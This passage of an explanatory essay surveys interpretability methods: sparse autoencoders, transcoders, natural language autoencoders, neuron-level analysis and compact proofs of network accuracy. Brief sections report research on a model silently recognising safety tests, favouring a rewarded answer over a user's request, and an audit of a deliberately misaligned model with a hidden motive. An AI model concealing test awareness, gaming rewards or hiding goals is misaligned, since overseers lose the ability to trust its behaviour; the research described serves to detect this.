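$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so f lists how strongly each feature is active, and â is the reconstruction. There are usually far more features than numbers in the activation. Training minimises

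$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes active features costly.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the SAE has three features, whose directions point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These directions add up to zero, so there are many ways to write the activation (2, 0). For example, it equals two units of the first feature, or three units of the first plus one of each of the others. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training pushes the SAE toward the description with one active feature. The penalty also makes the feature's strength slightly too low. With λ = 0.4, the total loss is lowest at a strength of 1.8 instead of 2.

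Nobody has a list of the features a real network uses, so researchers can't check whether an SAE's features are correct. They can calculate its error and count its active features, and these became the standard scores. Low error suggests that little is missing, and a small number of active features suggests that a person could read them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which describes an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4, added other measures, such as whether the SAE finds expected features and whether a short description picks out the inputs that activate a feature.

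An SAE can get excellent scores on both standard measures and still be worthless. If it has one feature for every activation in the training data, it reconstructs each activation perfectly with a single active feature, but it is as uninformative as the table of the dial network's 144 outputs. A score based on description length, the number of bits needed to write everything down, would penalise such a long list of features. Méloux and colleagues note that SAEs can also produce plausible-looking features for networks with random weights.

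Training an SAE to reconstruct activations can also distort its features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that this happens when the SAE has too few features and the network's own features are correlated. Suppose "Paris" and "France" often occur together and the SAE has room for only one of them. It can lower its average error by mixing part of the other concept into that feature, but the feature is then wrong whenever Paris appears without France. The chosen number of features therefore affects what an SAE seems to discover.

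To see whether an error matters, researchers put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. How large the damage looks depends heavily on the scale used to report it. If the model's loss is 3.0, and it rises to 3.2 with the reconstruction and to 12 with zeros in its place (zero ablation), the SAE "recovers" 8.8/9, or 98%, of the loss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that even the best SAEs of the time usually degraded a language model's predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. One commenter agreed that zero ablation makes the recovered share misleadingly large. In another reply, Neel Nanda pointed out that the conversion to computing power is hard to do well, and suggested reporting the plain change in loss.

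### A copy that works differently

A transcoder is an SAE trained to predict a layer's output from the layer's input, rather than reconstruct its own input, so it can substitute for the layer's calculation.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that researchers, himself included, underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE describes only the activation, for example as two units of "France" and one of "food". Those features add up to the activation, even if they are an awkward choice. A transcoder's features describe steps in the computation, in which a pattern in the input causes a pattern in the output. This description can be false even if every feature is readable and the error is low.

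Olah, who works at Anthropic, demonstrated the problem with a layer that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, so that −0.4 becomes 0.4. The original layer uses two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

One neuron handles positive values, the other handles negative values, and no number affects any other. In the basic training data, each number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the original neurons.

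He then made about 5% of the training inputs identical. This repeated input, p, has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(k\,(p \cdot x) - b)$$

to the output. The term p · x is the sum of the first three numbers, and k and b are constants. The feature is active when that sum is large enough, and it then produces all three 1s at once. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The transcoder's ordinary features for the three positions also changed, so that they no longer respond to p.

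The original layer does not treat the repeated datapoint p specially. The transcoder learns to, because the sparsity penalty is lower when it handles p with one active feature instead of three. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the product of the two determined whether datapoint features formed. Ordinary web text is full of repeated passages, such as licences and cookie notices, so the conditions for this are not unusual.

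An example with made-up weights shows where the two mechanisms differ. Let k = 1 and b = 2, and let the ordinary feature for the first number be ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃). The features for the second and third numbers follow the same pattern. The example leaves out negative inputs.

| First three inputs | Original | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
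| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.95, 0.95) |

An average over ordinary inputs would barely reflect these mistakes. If each number is non-zero 5% of the time, two or more of the first three are non-zero in only about 0.7% of the random inputs. New test data of the same kind would contain few such inputs and many copies of p, which the transcoder gets right. On data where pairs are common, the transcoder would regularly be wrong by half.

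The last row suggests a remedy. Lowering the first input should lower only the first output, but in the transcoder it lowers all three. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of how much each output responds to a slight change in each input, and Olah added a penalty for differences between the two tables:

$$\lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

Calculating this in full would take a huge amount of computation, so he compared how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in random directions. The penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the ordinary features for those positions remained slightly distorted.

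A transcoder can also satisfy this penalty in an unintended way. A feature with large weights and a very high threshold is barely active, so it adds little to the sparsity penalty, but it has a large effect on the Jacobian. A sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active features makes this harder. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model. If superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons, he expects the Jacobian to contain one large effect for that feature and nine small ones that are by-products of sharing neurons.

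Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a lab meeting, and an example built to fail can't show how often real transcoders fail. Real transcoders can also stray only so far from the original model, because each one replaces a single layer and has to match the original again at the end of that layer. Similarly, a mergesort forced to match quicksort's list after every step would probably have to become quicksort.

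Even when features are accurate, the connections between them may not be. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines weights that link two readable features only because many features share the same limited space. Such a weight can be large even if the two features are never active together, so someone who reads the weights may see a function that the model doesn't have.

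### Rebuilding an activation from a text

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, apply the same idea to prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the language model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and outputs an activation. Training has three stages:

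1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each one.
2. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions.
3. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions and earns a higher reward the more closely the reconstructor's output matches the original activation. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions.

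The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Always predicting h̄ gives a score of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. NLAs typically scored 0.3–0.4 after the second stage and 0.6–0.8 after the third.

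The reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments that skipped the first two stages, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the score kept rising. The finished NLAs get their readable style from the imitation stage. The prompt for that stage's descriptions asked Opus to imagine what a model must be "thinking about", which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

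The researchers ran five tests where they could tell what information an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. The descriptions became more informative during training, though some gains were small. On one test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. To look for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so it didn't depend much on the exact wording.

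The descriptions also contained false statements about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even though reconstruction improved. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the prompt was the first line of a couplet about a carrot, but the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

### How a good reconstruction can come from a false text

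Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction of the activation became. Deleting true claims worsened it more, on average, than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the input worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones, so some false claims do help to rebuild the activation.

An example involving a text about Korean history suggests how a false detail can still help reconstruct an activation. The description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a historical source that the text never cites. The reconstructor can't check this against the text. If the source's title reliably leads it to an activation for Korean historical records, the false detail helps as much as a true statement of the topic would. Claims about themes were true more often than specific details, and claims that recurred across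 neighbouring positions in the text were also more reliable.

A false statement barely lowers the score if it concerns something that accounts for little of the variance. Suppose one direction in the activations has the value +1 if the model recognises a safety test and −1 if it doesn't, equally often, and that this direction accounts for 1% of the variance. A description that leaves this out and gets everything else right scores 0.99. If the description gets it wrong every time, and the reconstructor uses the wrong value, the error in this direction is 2 instead of 1. The squared error is then 4% of the variance, so the description still scores 0.96, well above any of the real NLAs.

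A false description could even score 1. Because the two copies train together, the reconstructor could learn to reverse the verbalizer's text if it always said the opposite of the truth. Translating the text into French wouldn't reveal this, because the translation would be false in the same way. The imitation stage makes such a reversal unlikely, since both copies start from the ordinary meanings of words, but the reward doesn't prevent it.

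Editing the text is a better test, because if the description were in a reversed code, the edit would push the model in the wrong direction. In the couplet, Opus 4.6 normally rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" or "house" became the most common. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the model's activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, although it did in a smaller model when the team chose a different layer.

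In another test, the instructions rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more than a random change to the activation did. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme test, because the edit didn't contain the answer. However, the model's original preference for even numbers was hard to reproduce through the public version of Opus 4.6.

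NLAs have been most convincing as a source of ideas that researchers then check by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began, and in one case before the prompt's only obvious cue, the word "vodka". The team therefore suspected that someone had translated the questions but not the answers in some training examples, and they found such examples in the data.

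Claims about what a model represents but never writes down are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test. They counted a conversation as positive if the description of any of 50 sampled positions mentioned a test. Of 50 ordinary coding conversations, 2 were positive, and both were about designing tests. More than 5% of conversations were positive on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate generally fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they pushed the activations towards the idea of a test and fell when they pushed them away from it.

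These comparisons support treating one score on the measure as higher or lower than another, but not treating a score as a probability. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model's own output did. This may be partly because sampling only 50 positions from a long answer can easily miss the relevant sentence, but even descriptions from positions next to the model's explicit remarks about a test failed to mention one.

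NLAs also helped in an exercise where an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model, though most attempts still failed. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools, including SAEs. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it could use information in its own weights as well as in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and they warn that the verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

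### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Nick Cammarata, who helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous in 2020, now thinks the field drew the wrong lesson from it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are readable building blocks. On this view, researchers have kept refining reconstruction objectives while usually ignoring the network they wanted to understand.

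*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, says better tools showed that the famous neuron in InceptionV1 detects V shapes. Fox faces, jets of water and the fronts of cars activate it, and round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Cammarata blames the rest of the confusion on an architecture that made the later layers overflow. In a version with modern improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, whereas earlier researchers had found almost none that were.

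Cammarata also tested superposition directly by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining it from scratch. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, such a severe shortage should produce neurons that mix unrelated concepts. Instead, all ten were interpretable, though they responded more broadly. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten separate detectors for curves at different angles. SAE features, by contrast, responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, which suggests that the SAE had created some of the mixing it was supposed to remove.

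The essay gives a preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately as two "poles". By this estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

What counts as one job is a matter of judgement. One neuron first detected "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and sees it as a single, sensible line of growth. A stricter judge could count a sound and a phrase as two jobs. Someone looking for a connection afterwards can find one between many pairs of things, so the 90% figure is weak evidence by itself. Cammarata says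 the figure depends on the thresholds and should be used only as a rough guide.

Predictions are harder to adjust afterwards. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. For strong activations, values simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The team also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

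Random texts are an easy comparison. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "American states" would still separate its passages from most random ones. Passages about Utah would be a fairer test. The 73% figure is more impressive because it requires the right activation strengths at the right positions, but it covers only the range where neurons are most active. The paper notes that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

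Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This figure has drawn the most detailed criticism. The model is a mixture of experts, so many of its layers contain alternative sub-networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the test left one always-active sub-network untouched. Counting it raises the share of neurons that the model keeps from about 8% to about 18%, or to 12% with a more efficient way of choosing them.

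The same post measures how many neurons 23 models need to stay within a 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a model chose one word. Even if each neuron is clear, explaining the model's behaviour still requires knowing which neurons matter and how they combine.

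testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. A description that works on familiar text may fail on inputs that make a model behave unexpectedly, and these are a large part of the reason for doing interpretability at all.

Other research partly supports Cammarata. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 added "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated even though its output is simple, and an existing automated description of the neuron hadn't mentioned John. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis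 for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers report that neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering models.

The other tools would still be needed even if neurons were readable. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects neurons to be free of superposition but expects something like it in the residual stream, which NLAs describe. The residual stream is the running list of numbers to which all parts of a transformer add their outputs. Cammarata's approach has a clear advantage over transcoders, because a neuron is part of the original calculation and can't introduce a mechanism of its own. A description of the neuron can still be wrong, so it needs the same tests as any other description.

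### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should first ask for the replacement's error on inputs that differ from the training data, broken down by type of input. The most useful inputs separate things that usually occur together. For Olah's transcoder, that means testing (1, 1, 0) as well as (1, 1, 1). For a language model, it could mean testing the first half of a common licence followed by different text. testingthewaters suggests testing gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A reviewer should also ask how much repeated text the replacement's training data contained, and whether removing duplicates changes its features.

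The next requested test is a matching intervention, in which researchers make the same change to the original and the copy, then compare how the outputs change. Small changes would expose the datapoint feature in the last row of the table, but larger ones are also necessary because a transcoder can imitate the original's response to small changes without imitating its response to larger ones. For a description in words, researchers can edit one claim, rebuild the activation from the edited description and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the edit implies.

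A single successful edit isn't enough to confirm an explanation of a model. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Two other vectors each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered for a third, unrelated one. Researchers should therefore try several strengths, report side effects on other behaviour, and compare the edit with random changes of the same size.

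Finally, the reviewer needs to know what the reconstruction leaves out. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 misses 30% of the variance, and the relevant information may be in that 30%. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the corresponding remainder in SAEs, so at least that half isn't random noise. A direct check is to run the model once with only the reconstruction and once with only the remainder. If the behaviour being explained persists with only the remainder, the features or sentences have missed at least one way the model produces it, however high the reconstruction score.

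## Using the length of a proof to measure understanding

A reconstruction score shows how much an explanation leaves out, but not whether the missing part could ever change the network's answer. For a small network, researchers can settle this by proving a lower bound on the network's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the length of such a proof to measure understanding.

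Anyone can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on every possible input and recording the results. This takes no understanding, but the proof is extremely long. Someone who knows how the network works can write a shorter proof by covering many inputs at once, just as someone who knows that two even numbers have an even sum doesn't need to check every pair. So if two proofs guarantee the same accuracy, the shorter one should reflect more understanding.

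### What counts as a proof, and how long it is

Each proof has two parts. One is a program C that takes the weights of a network M and calculates a number b. The other is a mathematical argument that C's result is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

$$b = C(M) \le P_x[M(x) \text{ is correct}]$$

The argument is short and applies to every network of the same design, so nearly all of the proof's length comes from the record of the program's run. Gross and colleagues estimate proof length by counting the arithmetic operations in that run. They don't count the time people spend studying the network or searching for the proof.

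The tightness of the bound is b divided by the true accuracy. A program that always returns 0 is valid and very short, but its bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. Running a perfect network on half of its inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50% with half the computation of running it on all of them. A proof is evidence of understanding only if its bound is tighter than the one obtained by using the same amount of computation to run the network on some of its inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* treats tightness as a measure of an explanation's accuracy and compactness as a measure of its simplicity, and notes that the two are in tension.

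To guarantee a result, the prover has to assume the worst about everything the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It replaces the activations of the unexplained parts with the values that would hurt performance most. Suppose the explained parts put the right answer 5 points ahead, and the unexplained parts can cut that lead by at most 3. The right answer then wins by at least 2 points. If the unexplained parts could cut the lead by 6, the prover would have to count the input as wrong, even if the network gets it right.

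A false explanation can therefore only make the bound looser or the proof longer, whereas in causal scrubbing it can produce a falsely high score. Gross gave two further examples of the difference in a March 2025 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Naming the whole network as the explanation passes causal scrubbing, but it doesn't shorten a proof. The description "it computes the maximum" doesn't shorten a proof either. It is short and may be true, but it doesn't explain how the network computes the maximum. A compact proof compresses the work of running the network on all its inputs, rather than the network itself.

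### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer with one attention head and no MLP layers. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The researchers trained 151 such models from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

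The models all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 39, the 40 therefore gets just over three quarters of the attention, and the 39 gets nearly all the rest. If the head attended only to one number, that number's logit would be about 22 points higher than the logit of a typical other number. With the attention split, the logit for 40 is about 12 points higher than the logit for 39.

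The order of the numbers also affects the output slightly, as does the direct path, which carries information about the last number straight to the output. The direct path's contributions to the logits are typically about 2.5 points. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

### How each piece of knowledge shortens the proof

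The first shortcut relies only on knowing that the model gets the answer by attending to one number, and treats everything else as error. An attention head outputs a weighted average, so a mixture of competing numbers can't cause more error than the worst of them would alone. If the model answers 40 on all the simpler versions of the example, such as 12, 40, 12, 39 and 7, 40, 7, 39, it must also answer 40 on 12, 40, 7, 39.

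It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues also assume the worst possible order. This leaves about 64³ (262,000) combinations, times a small factor for how many copies of each number there are. They call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

A sub-cubic proof cannot check every combination of three numbers. The attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its own size, so the prover can group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for what the head copies from them. It also makes a separate worst-case assumption about the direct path.

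This takes less computation, but it fails when another number is close to the maximum. In the sequence 39, 39, 39, 40, the three 39s together receive about 47% of the attention, and 40 leads by only about 1.5 points. A worst-case direct path could reverse this lead, so the prover counts such sequences as wrong. Suppose a proof covered only sequences in which every other number either equals the maximum or is at least 5 below it. Only 77% of sequences meet this condition, so the proof couldn't guarantee more than 77% accuracy, even for a perfect model.

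The worst cases for separate parts of a model can also be incompatible. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between −10 and 10. The total is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −20, which would require y to be −10 in the first part and 10 in the second. The "mean+diff trick" moves the average effect of the first part into the second before finding the minimum, which gives the correct answer of 0.

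The last shortcut concerns the table of attention scores, which has 64 rows for the last number in the sequence and 64 columns for the number attended to. If every row is a multiple of a single row, the table is rank-one, and 128 numbers describe it instead of 4,096. The models' tables are close to rank-one. The largest singular value, which measures the strength of the table's main pattern, is about 620 times the second largest.

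| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 models | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with nearly rank-one attention | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
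| Same, with a similar shortcut for the direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees 95% accuracy. With the same number of operations, brute force would cover far less than 0.01% of the sequences.

The saving in computation grows with the length of the sequence. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

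### Does a shorter proof really reflect more understanding?

The last column of the table gives unexplained dimensionality, Gross and colleagues' attempt to measure understanding separately. It is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour completely, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs only three tables of 64 by 64 numbers, for attention, copying and the direct path, and two small tables for position. The total is 12,800 values, or about 2¹⁴.

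Across all the proofs, shorter ones tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, but this correlation comes mostly from the difference between brute force and the other strategies. Of the 102 proof strategies, one is brute force, one is cubic and the other 100 are variants of the sub-cubic proof. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the table, the number of unexplained dimensions stays between 2¹² and 2¹³, while the guaranteed accuracy ranges from 0.283 to 0.702. The correlation supports the claim that some understanding makes a proof much shorter, but it is weak evidence that proof length can rank two good explanations.

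A weak bound may mean that the explanation is poor, or only that the prover didn't find a useful mathematical technique. The mean+diff trick, for example, doubles the guaranteed accuracy without changing the rounded number of operations or unexplained dimensions. Using it well requires knowing which parts of the model barely vary, so it draws on some understanding, but it is also a mathematical technique.

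Gross and colleagues also checked whether models that fit the explanation more closely get tighter bounds from proofs of equal length. For proofs that treat attention as rank-one, they compared the tightness of the bound with the ratio of the first singular value to the second. The clearest trend was

$$\frac{b}{\text{true accuracy}} = 0.00020 \times \text{ratio} + 0.44$$

with an R² of 0.41, which means that the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness. The effect is real but small. A model with a ratio of 750 would have a bound only about five percentage points tighter than one with a ratio of 490. In four other sets of models, with longer sequences or more possible numbers, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

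Comparing bounds from proofs of different lengths can be misleading. Within one kind of proof, a more faithful explanation goes with a tighter bound, but across all the proofs, more understanding goes with looser bounds because the shorter proofs discard details of the model. A judge should therefore compare explanations at equal proof length, or look at the whole trade-off between length and tightness.

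### Why small errors ruin a bound

Approximating the attention table leaves a remainder that looks like random noise. Calculating this remainder exactly means multiplying four matrices, and the shortest proofs can't afford to do that. They have to limit the size of the product using only cheap facts about the matrices. In one model, Gross and colleagues compared several ways of doing this:

| Method | Largest difference the remainder could make between two attention scores |
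|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85, the true value |
| Best shortcut, which multiplies out only some of them | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 |
| Limit the differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 |

On the same scale, raising a number by 1 adds about 7 to its attention score. The true remainder is too small to make the model attend more to 39 than to 40. With a limit of 43, the prover can't rule out that the model mixes up numbers six apart. With a limit of 2,732, it can't rule out any mix-up, since the scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440.

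The limits grow because the prover has to assume the errors in each matrix line up with those in the next as badly as possible. In the real model they mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel, and call this problem compounding structureless error. Ordinary ablation avoids it by testing typical cases. When Gross and colleagues set the part of attention that depends on position to zero, average accuracy only changed from 0.9992 to 0.9993. That is good evidence that this part is unimportant, but it doesn't prove it is harmless for every input.

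Gross compared the task to explaining how a person grows. A biologist can describe the processes of growth, but a proof would also have to show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses. Similarly, interpretability researchers mostly study the structure present in a network, whereas a prover also has to rule out harmful structure that might be hidden in the rest.

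### Can proofs cover large networks?

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the original project, concluded that proofs will not scale to large networks. It now studies how to replace proofs with best guesses about the parts that nobody can explain. Gross is more optimistic and told Filan that he hadn't yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling, but that the networks would have to change.

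One change would be to train a network further so that the noise disappears. This is harder when activity that is noise for one task is useful for another. For example, randomly chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so they interfere little with one another. But it is difficult to prove this for a particular set of directions with little computation, because the proof has to check every pair. Gross suggested replacing random arrangements with systematic ones that come with a guarantee.

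He thought developers might accept this tradeoff when the stakes are extremely high. For models as companies deploy them, he didn't expect any useful proof beyond running the model and merging a few nearly identical inputs. His disagreement with the Alignment Research Center is narrower than it seems, because both expect proofs about today's large networks to fail. They differ on whether to change the network or the standard of proof.

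Better automated provers would help with part of the problem, because they could find tricks that people miss, and the search wouldn't count towards the length of the proof. But they couldn't find a short argument for why the errors in a network cancel out if no such argument exists.

### Group operations and modular addition

The most convincing follow-up concerns networks that combine two shuffles of five items into one. There are 120 possible shuffles, so there are 14,400 pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explained these networks as multiplying matrices that represent the shuffles. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) instead described neurons that respond identically to every shuffle in a coset, a particular kind of set of related shuffles.

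Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a symmetry that both accounts had missed. In an idealised version of the network, this symmetry makes all the pairs equivalent, so running the idealised network once settles its accuracy on all 14,400. Their proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build the idealised network.
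2. Calculate how far its right answer leads the best wrong answer.
3. Work out the most that the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is greater than the difference.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Checking the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The speed advantage should grow with the number of shuffles, because the computation needed to check the proof grows with the square of that number, while brute force grows with the cube.

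For about half of the networks, the proof guaranteed nothing. When the team inspected these, they found that many did not work the way the explanation described. Some lacked part of the expected structure, and others had a flaw in it that was associated with worse performance and larger weights. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. This is good evidence for the method, because the failed proofs led the researchers to networks they had misunderstood.

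Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the 100 networks. Interventions had seemed to support the account, but they also seemed to support it when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network it can't describe, so the proofs were a stricter test here than the interventions. They warn, however, that a vacuous bound, one that guarantees nothing, isn't strong evidence against an explanation. The coset account does describe real features of the neurons, and the team may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning it into a proof.

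Gross also told Filan about a proof for modular addition, the task the dial network performs. The researchers found that the network approximates the area under a curve by adding up boxes, which made the proof much shorter. The bounds were still fairly loose, because they couldn't explain why the boxes that are too large offset the boxes that are too small so well. In the group-operation proofs, he said, checking the idealised network takes very little computation, and essentially all of the work goes into accounting for errors.

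### Proofs from crosscoders

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to construct a proof from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers from a single list of features. The prover first assumes that the crosscoder is perfect and calculates the model's loss from its features. The prover then limits how wrong that assumption can be, one layer at a time:

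$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

Here εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, Kₗ is the largest factor by which that layer can multiply an existing error, and tₗ is the new error that the layer adds. If each layer can double an error and adds 0.01, the largest possible error after ten layers is 10.23, more than a thousand times the error from one layer.

Part of the new error comes from features that interact. A proof is shorter if the prover can follow each feature separately, but a neuron may respond to several at once. For each neuron and input, the study therefore counts every feature except the dominant one as error. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the dominant feature on average accounted for only 30% of the total strength of a neuron's features.

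Adding a penalty for interactions when training the crosscoder raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. In tests on the middle layer, a penalised crosscoder reduced to its dominant features kept 63% of the performance that its full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Stronger penalties reduced the quality of the full reconstruction, so an explanation that is easier to prove things about can also match the model less closely.

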